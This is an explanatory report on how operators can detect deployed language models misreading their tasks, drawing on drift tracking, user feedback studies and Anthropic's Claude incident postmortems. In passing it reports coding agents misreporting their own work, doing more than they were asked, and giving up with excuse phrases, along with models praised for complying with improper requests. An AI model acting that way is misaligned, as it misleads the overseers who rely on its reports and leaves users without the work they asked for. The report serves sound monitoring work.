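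*Relay auditing* checks whether companies that resell access to other companies' models have substituted cheaper ones. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so 50 replies to each of five questions form a recognisable pattern, which the researchers compare with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted source. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct.

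### What an alarm leaves open

These methods are sensitive because almost any change to a model affects the outputs they test. The answer to "x" or to a request for a random number shifts when the provider fine-tunes the model, replaces it or moves it to other hardware, so an alarm gives almost no information about what happened. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the tokens were different but their probabilities were the same, which probably means that the provider had only changed how its software splits text into tokens. Neither live monitoring run measured whether the models did any task differently after a change, so the share of such alarms that come with a misreading is unknown.

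B3IT's prompts are also unsuited to testing for misreading. They work because the model is undecided about how to answer them, whereas a good discriminating ticket gets the same label every time until the sorter changes its rule.

Fixed inputs sent straight to the provider, such as these test questions or the letter "x", also miss misreadings that come from the system prompt or build up over a long conversation. They don't change when users' messages do, so if a price rise brings in many angry messages about bills, they can miss misreadings that only those messages trigger.

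Sending the test questions through the harness helps only somewhat. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings. Minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on replies, raised an alarm in up to 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, raised an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. But for both models, some of the larger changes never raised an alarm. An alarm is therefore a poor guide to how much a change in the harness matters.

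Other auditors try to ignore such changes. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit that should still work when the system prompt or the serving software changes, and *API-TAIL* (2026) compares replies with those from a range of legitimate settings instead of a single reference. This makes sense for catching a dishonest reseller, but it removes a useful signal for the ticket sorter, because an edited system prompt is one of the more likely reasons for it to misread its task.

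### From an alarm to a test of the task

The paper on log-probability tracking suggests using the method to trigger more thorough checks. Its 37 detected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year, and B3IT's eight amount to about 2.4. At either rate, it would be practical for the internet provider to have someone spend a day on every alarm.

The test should run the 40 discriminating tickets and a frozen set of ordinary checked tickets through the whole pipeline. The operator then compares each ticket's label with its label from before the alarm, using a paired significance test for the ordinary tickets. If no labels have changed beyond the usual noise, the operator can note the date, record a new baseline for the tracker and leave the sorter alone. If the calmly worded outage tickets have gone from "urgent" to "normal", the operator should stop relying on the sorter's labels until somebody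 fixes it.

Before relying on this test, the operator should find out what it can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) follows the method laboratories use to check a scale. He first compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. He then creates changes of known strength by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice, varying the share that is subtly harmful from none to all, and finds the smallest change the test detects.

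The internet provider could do the same without any training. It would run the tickets through the current sorter twice to measure the noise, then run them again after adding a bad line to the prompt, such as "treat upset customers as urgent". Sending only a quarter of the tickets through the bad prompt would simulate a milder fault. If the test misses a fault that the operator planted, it will probably miss the same fault when it occurs by accident.

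An overall score can hide a local change, as in Li's simulation. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them shifted clearly. If a test set has 40 discriminating tickets and 500 ordinary ones, ten new mistakes on the discriminating tickets lower the score on those tickets by 25 points but the overall score by less than 2. The operator should therefore report the two sets separately.

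Kaplan found that the effect of harmful training advice on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, depended on whether it reasoned in writing before answering, a setting that operators often change to save money. With reasoning on, its answers barely differed from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan was measuring harmful tendencies, not misread tasks, but operators can easily check for a similar effect by testing the sorter with the reasoning setting it uses in production, and testing it again if anyone changes that setting.

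When a test finds no errors, its results should include an upper bound on the error rate. If the sorter gets all 40 discriminating tickets right, the bound used earlier for false alarms is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), so the sorter could still be getting up to about 7% of tickets like these wrong.

Some companies skip the tracker and run the task test every day. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service chatbots that reruns all its tests daily against the live prompt. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system treats this as drift and drafts a repaired prompt for the operator to review. This also covers changes in the system prompt, but the rule for detecting drift needs to allow for noise. With 200 tests that each fail by chance 1% of the time, at least one fails on 87% of days. An operator who accepts a new prompt each time will keep changing the prompt in response to noise, and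 each change could introduce a misreading.

For the ticket sorter, a reasonable compromise is to run the task test after every alarm, after every edit to the prompt or settings, and once a week regardless. If the sorter works through its queue in one conversation, some of the test tickets should go in near the end of the day. The test can't cover the angry letters that follow a price rise, because no ticket stored before the rise resembles them, so somebody has to read a random sample of the new tickets.

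## What users' reactions in the logs reveal

Users read far more of a model's output than any checker does. When the ticket sorter marks a billing complaint urgent, an on-call engineer opens the ticket, sees that nobody has lost service, and responds, perhaps by correcting the label. Reactions such as correcting, editing, rephrasing or interrupting are called *implicit feedback*. This feedback takes almost no effort to collect, and it covers whatever customers send. But people react for many reasons besides a misreading, and often they don't react at all.

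### Seven reactions, from most to least informative

| Reaction | Example | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correction that states what was wanted | An engineer replies, "This is about a bill. Only page me when someone has no service." | The right label and the rule behind it |
| Edit | The engineer changes "urgent" to "normal" | The right label, but not the reason |
| Rephrasing | A customer without a connection reports it again in other words | The first response missed something, and the new wording may show what |
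| Interruption | The engineer stops the sorter halfway through the queue | Something looked wrong, or was slow, or was no longer needed |
| Escalation | A customer phones and asks for a manager | The matter is serious to the customer, but the fault could be anywhere in the company |
| Thumbs-down | The engineer clicks a button next to the label | One person disliked one output |
| Abandonment | A customer never writes again | Possibly nothing, since the problem may be solved |

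Some experimental evidence supports ranking detailed corrections above other reactions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had two models revise them, with or without a comment from a simulated user. A comment that explained the fix raised the share of repaired answers by 9 percentage points for the stronger model and 32 for the weaker one. A comment that only named the problem raised it by 6 and 17 points, and a bare "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, raised it by 3 and 10.

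Thumbs ratings are also rare. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit ratings at 1–3% and note that these users often have extreme opinions. If users rated 2% of the day's 1,000 tickets, the operator would have 20 ratings, which would reveal only a very large drop in accuracy even if the raters were typical.

Users interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% of cases, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Of these reasons, only the first suggests that the agent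 misread the task, and it includes cases where the user had left something out of the request.

The timing of an interruption can help show why the user stopped the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. At that point the user has just read what the agent is about to do, so an interruption probably means that the plan was not what the user wanted. The user's next message can also help explain the interruption. In one session, the user asked for changes to a README file, the page that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, which suggests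 that the user thought the request had been clear and the agent had misread it.

### How often people push back, and about what

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took the conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, where people came to compare models, and WildChat, where people got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. The labels covered praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error with or without a correction, and asking for something that was missing. Most later messages contained feedback:

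| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These figures don't show that nearly everyone is unhappy, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked them for containing feedback. People who have what they need also tend to leave, so the fifth message usually comes from someone who still wants something changed. Even trained readers sometimes disagreed when labeling messages. Two annotators had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

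Praise was rare in these conversations, and it isn't good evidence that a model is doing its task. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read those requests, they saw users praising the model for going along with improper ones. A ticket sorter that misreads its task could be praised in a similar way. The double-billed customer whose complaint reached an engineer within minutes may well write back with thanks.

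Developers also push back often. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of prompts, and interrupted it in another 4.5% of turns. The pushback rate depended heavily on the kind of work, and was 74% for prompts about the visible parts of a website or app. If such prompts grew from 10% to 30% of the total and the rate for everything else stayed at 43%, overall pushback would rise from 46% to 52% without any change in the agent.

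The most detailed account of what developers complain about is by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions and to label each one, sometimes with more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
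| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical situation | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran commands wrongly | 3% |

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer's request had left out something important. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages. Misreading may also have caused some of the other problems. In 39% of the episodes where the agent did too much, it had also misread what the developer wanted, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

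The cause of a complaint is harder to identify than the complaint itself. In a sample of 100 episodes, two human annotators agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, and the model that labeled the episodes marked the cause as impossible to determine from the log in 27% of all episodes. An operator who reads "this still doesn't work" knows the output was bad, but has to look at the output to find out whether the deployed model misread the task or understood it and made a mistake.

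### What a weak detector does to a dashboard

Operators can't read every message, so they have a model look for user feedback and plot how often it finds some. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback in their fully labelled conversations, 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback (its *precision*), and it flagged 35.9% of all the messages that contained feedback (its *recall*).

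Suppose users send 1,000 follow-up messages in a week and 300 contain feedback. A detector with this recall finds 0.359 × 300, or about 108 of them. If these make up 61.1% of its flags, the total number of flags is

*108 / 0.611 ≈ 176*

The dashboard shows 176 feedback messages instead of 300. About 68 of the flags are wrong, and 192 messages with feedback are missing.

Now the sorter starts to misread its task, and the number of messages with feedback rises by a third, to 400. The detector still finds 35.9% of them and wrongly flags about 10% of the other messages, so the count on the dashboard rises by only 15%, to about 202. The operator could apply the same correction as for a model judge's pass rate, but with a detector this weak, the correction multiplies random error by almost four.

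Changing the detector alone can also change how much feedback the dashboard shows. Liu and colleagues compared their prompt with an older one, which had a precision of 76.0% and a recall of 27.0%. On the same 1,000 messages, the older prompt would produce about 107 flags, so an operator who switched to the new prompt would see reported feedback rise by two thirds.

The detector's reported figures deserve some caution. Its accuracy is 41.6% for telling feedback from no feedback, but 55.4% for telling praise, complaints and neither apart. Merging praise and complaints into one "feedback" category can't make a correct label wrong, so the two accuracies can't describe the same set of labels. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model. Tang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-5.4, though only after a second pass in which the model checked its own findings against the conversation. That pass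 removed 46% of the episodes, and people who read 200 of the rest judged 93% to be genuine.

### Edits and kept work

A company can measure edits without interpreting anyone's words. Baumann and colleagues checked whether each line of code an agent wrote was in the version the developer finally saved. Only 59.4% of the lines remained, and developers had deleted 29.8%. Most of the deletions were real rejections, since 92 of the 100 checked by hand did not reappear in any form.

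But people can keep bad work because they haven't looked at it. Developers kept 65.0% of the lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the saved code, compared with 55.9% where they had written some of the code themselves. An automatic security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the almost fully agent-written code, about three times the rate in the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that developers may have kept more of the agent's code either because it was better or because they scrutinized it less. The scan results make the second explanation seem quite plausible.

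Retention also changes with the people in the sample. In the April 2026 release of the same dataset, developers kept 44.3% of the agents' code. By September the figure was 59.4%, but the number of software projects had grown from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code had fallen from 85% to 69%. Newer models may well have helped, but the comparison can't separate their effect from the change in developers and tools.

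For the ticket sorter, the equivalent measure is the share of labels that staff leave unchanged. This measure can miss wrong labels in the normal queue, because on-call engineers see only urgent tickets. On the day with 240 mistakes, the engineers could correct every wrong label they saw, and 120 customers without service would still be in the normal queue. An operator who counts edits has to know which outputs someone checked.

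### Who stays silent

Most failures in ordinary chats seem to pass without comment. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations, based on signals that it and two other models had marked. It found failures in 62,557 conversations, and in 79% of these the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. One common type, which they call the *silent mismatch*, is a misreading in the sense used here. The model pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't mention it.

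The 79% figure for invisible failures partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of the whole sample, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain in a later one. In longer conversations the figure was 50%, so an operator who relied on complaints would still miss half of the failures there. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. That result is weak evidence about how users react, because these exchanges also ended with the model's reply.

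The users who do complain aren't typical. In a later study of about 21,000 conversations, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a model rate how skilfully each user worked with AI:

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures with no overt reaction | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with a visible failure, per 1,000 | about 35 | about 500 |

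The last row follows from the other two. The most fluent users had under three times as many failures as the least fluent, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but about 14 times as many visible failures. Some of this gap comes from how fluency was defined, since the model rated users as fluent partly for questioning and refining its answers. Still, if a product attracts more people who accept whatever they get, complaints will fall even if the model is getting worse.

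Beginners are also more likely to leave when a session runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among those that ran into trouble, 19% of apparent novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic inferred success from the transcripts and could not see whether anyone used the code later. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, but Anthropic notes that they may just be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for.

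Some failures never reach the logs. If a developer throws away all of an agent's work, the tool that Baumann and colleagues used doesn't publish the session. A model gave the sessions they had an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If missing failures made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

In the ticket example, customers' silence could make a misreading look like an improvement. Suppose 30% of upset customers complain if they have to wait, but only 10% of calm ones do. Under the intended rule, the 120 upset customers with working connections wait in the normal queue, and 36 of them complain. When the sorter starts going by tone, the engineers help those customers at once, and the 120 calm customers without service wait instead. Only 12 of them complain. Complaints from these two groups therefore fall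 by two thirds as soon as the sorter starts to sort all 240 customers wrongly.

### Does acting on feedback help?

Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used feedback to improve models, and concluded that it is a noisy signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the signal is useful but that the usual evaluation hides its value. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models rewrite the answers that had caused them, once with the complaint in view and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then decided whether each new answer dealt with the complaint:

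| Model that rewrote the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The same judge then compared the two rewritten answers without seeing the complaint. It usually preferred the one written without feedback. In 215 cases, Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem only when given the complaint, so the judge should have preferred that answer every time, but it did so in 34% of them. For Qwen3-8B, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54% of 274 such cases.

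The judge could detect a single planted error, choosing a good answer over a copy containing the error at least 96% of the time. The rewritten answers, however, differed in many ways at once. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the judge seems to have favoured polish. An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this explanation. A scoring model preferred answers written in light of a complaint to answers written from scratch 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

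The figures of 34% and 54% are uncertain because a model also decided which answers counted as fixed. When people checked a sample of those decisions, their agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Kappa can be low when almost all cases fall into one category, so 0.24 may exaggerate the disagreement. But if the model's decisions were often wrong, some answers counted as wrongly rejected by the judge may not have been fixed at all. On the planted errors, where the evidence is more reliable, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 81% of the decisive cases for Qwen3-8B but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it still missed many genuine repairs by Gemini, the stronger model.

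An operator who changes the sorter's prompt after a complaint should give the judge the complaint, or at least the requirement behind it. Otherwise the dashboard may show a decline just after the operator has fixed the problem.

Some complaints don't call for a fix. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't a misreading, because nothing in the request ruled out cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model separate such personal wishes from feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model put 47.9% of the real complaints in the second group, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

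If the same proportion held for the dashboard with 176 flags, at most about 52 would be complaints that apply to other users. The rest can still be useful in bulk. One customer's wish for a shorter reply is a preference, but if 300 customers share it, the prompt probably leaves out a requirement.

### Users who adapt

People change how they work with a model as they get to know it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They apparently stop checking each action and interrupt when something goes wrong. If a company's staff go from half experienced to fully experienced over a year, interruptions rise from 7% to 9% of turns even if the agent does the same work.

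As developers learn which mistakes an agent tends to make, they may also start fixing them by hand without comment. Tang and colleagues point out that these workarounds don't appear in their logs. Developers are more likely to silently fix a small coding error than to let an agent ignore an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues observed a rise in the share of complaints about broken instructions, but this could come partly from developers no longer reporting small errors.

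Customers of the internet provider might learn that angry tickets get faster answers. People without service would then start writing in capitals, and a sorter that goes by tone would mark more of their tickets correctly. Its measured accuracy would improve and complaints would fall, but it would still be following the wrong rule, and new or polite customers would lose out.

It helps to compare similar users doing similar work, either by following the same group of staff over time or by reporting reactions separately for new and experienced users and for each kind of work. For example, Tang and colleagues found that the share of pushback that concerned misread intentions fell overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but they found no significant fall among users of code editors or users of command-line agents when they analysed each group separately. The overall fall is probably due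 to the growing share of command-line sessions, where misread intentions make up less of the pushback.

Complaints also cluster within projects. When one session in a software project contained pushback, the next session in that project did too 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Fifty complaints from one team are therefore weaker evidence than fifty from separate teams, because they are more likely to share a cause.

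### From a correction to a test

Users' reactions are most useful for suggesting which misreading to test for, which discriminating tickets can't do by themselves. If engineers change a dozen labels from "urgent" to "normal" in a week, the operator can look for what those tickets share. If nearly all are angry letters about bills, the sorter is probably going by tone, and the operator can run the 40 discriminating tickets to find out. The calm reports of outages matter most in that test, because engineers never saw the ones that the sorter put in the normal queue and so couldn't relabel them.

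A user's correction is harder to reuse when the model works through a long conversation. A recorded message such as "don't save the changes yet" makes no sense if a new version of the agent hasn't tried to save anything. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore has a model work out from a recorded session what the user wanted and what triggered each objection, then play that user in a session with a new agent. The method was tested on 89 sessions, with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. The second agent won 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With three other simulated users, the figure was between 51% and 56%, which could be due to chance.

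A simpler process is enough for the ticket sorter, because it gives each ticket only one label. The operator can check that the engineer who corrected the label was applying the intended rule and not just clearing a queue, then store the ticket with the corrected label. These tickets should go in the test set but not in the random sample used to estimate accuracy, because they were selected only after somebody noticed a mistake.

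## Incident reports and operators' own accounts

User complaints twice led Anthropic to investigate Claude and publish its findings. Both accounts give dates, causes and fixes, so they show how long a fault can last even when the operator has good tools and plenty of complaints.

### Claude, August to September 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's servers and software overlapped in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives this sequence:

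| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error sends about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Early August | Some users report worse answers |
| 25 August | A wrong setting makes some models occasionally write characters or code that don't belong |
| 25 or 26 August | New code for choosing words triggers a hidden bug in other software |
| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share the load sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
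| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
| 4 September | Anthropic corrects the routing and withdraws the new code for the model Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the new code for the model Opus 3 after more user reports |

Users noticed the problem first, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their early reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The routing error lasted 30 days before the first fix, which took another two weeks to reach every platform.

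A fault in 0.8% of requests is very hard to find by checking answers at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request had a 45% chance of a right answer instead of 95%. Overall accuracy would drop by 0.4 points, and by the formula used for the ticket sorter, an operator would need about 19,000 checked cases for an 80% chance of noticing. In the worst hour, the drop would be 8 points and about 65 cases would be enough. On any day in August, a dozen checked cases from the wrong servers would have revealed the fault if someone had grouped the results by server.

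The bad answers were also concentrated among certain users, because after one request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. Some of them had a thoroughly bad session while others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

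Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users were describing. Anthropic says this is partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For instance, if a coding test scores only the finished program, a model that writes a broken line and fixes it after getting an error message still gets full marks. A user who watches this happen comes away with a worse impression and also pays for the extra work.

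Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported. An explicit report was therefore useful even if it had little detail, because it gave engineers an example they could examine, unlike the silent reactions that fill most logs.

The third fault shows why problems can be difficult to reproduce. To choose the next token, Claude's servers sort the possible tokens by probability, and several chips share this work. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, which could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had found one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been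 hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate sorting step sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too.

The second fault was easier to recognise. Some people who asked a question in English got a Thai word in the middle of the answer. This is a rare case where a simple output statistic would have been good evidence by itself, because few harmless causes would raise the count of characters from unexpected alphabets. Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process. It has also said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, where the same routing errors could affect the evaluations.

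### Claude Code, March to April 2026

The next spring, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness:

| Change | In effect | What revealed the problem | Why earlier tests hadn't prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
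| Loss of earlier reasoning on every turn | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop | The original set showed no decline |

The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit are still available to the model on later turns. A cache stores recent conversations so they can be reused at lower cost, but drops them after a period of inactivity. After an hour away, a user's conversation would have to be reloaded anyway, so Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning once at that point. By mistake, the software removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving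 only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of an action, even the reasoning for that action was removed.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic staff using the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

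The bug also affected costs. Each removal changed the stored text, so the next request couldn't use the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. An operator who plotted cost per turn separately for sessions with and without a long pause might have seen the bug within a day. Cost per turn doesn't measure the quality of the answers, but in this case it was more direct evidence of the cause than the answers were.

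The length limit for Claude was 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final reply. Anthropic tested the limit for several weeks before release. It also ran a broader set of evaluations and reports a 3% drop on one of them, in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The evidence for this drop is fairly thin, because with enough evaluations one will drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. An operator whose model normally scores 80% needs about 1,100 independent tasks to have a good chance of noticing a drop of 3 points.

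None of the three changes affected the API, through which other companies' software reaches the models. Neither a log-probability tracker nor frozen test cases sent straight to the model would have detected the faults. Only tests that used the public version of Claude Code could have done so, and for the second fault the test session would also have had to sit idle for an hour first. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and release risky changes gradually.

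The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which users blame the model when the fault is in the tools or servers around it. Two cases from one company are too few to show how often this happens, but an operator should check recent changes to the harness before concluding that a provider has replaced the model.

### Which of these faults resemble a misread task?

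None of the three faults from 2025 is a good example of a misreading. When a chip drops the likeliest token, the model's output departs from the rule it was following, but the model hasn't adopted a new rule. The symptoms can still look alike. A ticket sorter that answers in one word would write "normal" whenever the fault dropped the token "urgent", and an operator who found polite reports of outages in the normal queue might well suspect the upset rule. The operator could tell the two causes apart by checking tickets on which the upset rule and the intended rule agree. A sorter that goes by tone marks the shop's angry report of an outage urgent every time, whereas a sorter with the chip fault gets that ticket wrong as often as the polite one.

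Lower effort is closer to inability, although a setting imposes the limit. Claude Code had the same instructions as before but spent less time working on them. It may also have been quicker to accept the first plausible meaning of a vague request, which would be a misreading, but Anthropic's account includes no test that could show this.

The lost reasoning comes closest to what people mean when they say a model has lost its grasp of a task. Suppose a developer asks for a faster search function, and Claude concludes that it mustn't rename the function because another program uses it. If that conclusion appears only in the reasoning, it is lost when the reasoning is. Claude can still see the request and its own edits, but it no longer has the reason it left the name alone, and a few turns later it may rename the function. This is partly a misreading, because the model now acts on a different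 interpretation of the request. It is also partly like the lost count in the ledger experiments, because restoring the missing text should fix it.

When Claude followed the length limit, it was obeying an instruction that Anthropic had added and that developers hadn't asked for and mostly didn't know about. For the developers, an agent that cuts its work short to save words is following the wrong rule, even though from Anthropic's perspective it was doing as it was told. The 3% drop doesn't show how much of the damage came from shorter work and how much from a change in how Claude understood the task.

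Perhaps two of the six faults involved misreading the task, and even those two can be classified only from descriptions of what went wrong. Nobody published results from before and after the faults began on cases that would distinguish misreading from other faults.

### One customer's audit of 6,852 sessions

While Anthropic was still investigating, a customer published its own measurements. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April 2026, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. The data came from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who had Claude itself analyse his logs and write the report, *Extended Thinking Is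 Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The report covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
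| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Reads per edit is a clever statistic because it doesn't require known correct answers and it measures how the agent works instead of how its answers sound. An agent that edits a file without reading it is likely to break something. In Vanik's logs, Claude sometimes inserted new code between a comment and the function that the comment described.

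But the number also depends on the work, and Vanik's work changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and his requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The baseline is also small. The 6.2% in the table corresponds to 72 edits, so the good period contained only about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 in the third column. Within the good period, the weekly figure had already dropped from 21.8 to 5.2 reads per edit.

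The larger workload can't be the whole explanation, because the figure had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the expansion. Something changed in February, either in Claude Code or in the kind of task Vanik was giving it. To tell which, someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same tasks.

The second measurement was the length of Claude's reasoning. Claude Code hid more and more of this text from early March, and all of it by 12 March. Each block of reasoning still carried a *signature*, a string of characters. In the 7,146 blocks where both were available, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning, so signatures were used to estimate the length of the hidden text. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After 12 March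 it was about 600.

Those last two figures undermine one of the report's main claims, that hiding the reasoning coincided precisely with the loss of quality. By the report's own estimates, most of the shortening happened before Claude Code hid any reasoning, and the reasoning got no shorter afterwards. The report also infers from variation over the day that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, but the hour with the longest reasoning, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks.

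The third signal was a list of more than 30 phrases that Vanik associated with giving up, such as "not caused by my changes", "should I continue?" and "good stopping point". Whenever Claude tried to stop, a small program searched its last message for these phrases and made Claude continue if it found one. The report gives 173 such events between 8 and 25 March and none before, though the total is approximate because the daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vanik added each phrase after an incident and described the program as unnecessary in the good period. If the zero comes from the program's own log, it may only mean that nobody was counting yet. Searching the old transcripts for the same phrases would give a proper baseline.

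Some matches will also be false alarms, since software does contain faults that predate the agent's work, and an agent that honestly reports one triggers the alarm. Still, other developers had noticed similar wording without being asked. On the forum Hacker News, several said that when they saw "simplest fix", they knew Claude was about to do something useless. Operators can use phrases like these to choose which outputs to read.

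### Anthropic's reply, and what the postmortem confirmed

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, answered on Hacker News a few days later under the name bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only what the program displays, not how much the model reasons. He suggested that an analysis of stored transcripts would find no reasoning in them, and that Claude might have mistaken this for an absence of reasoning.

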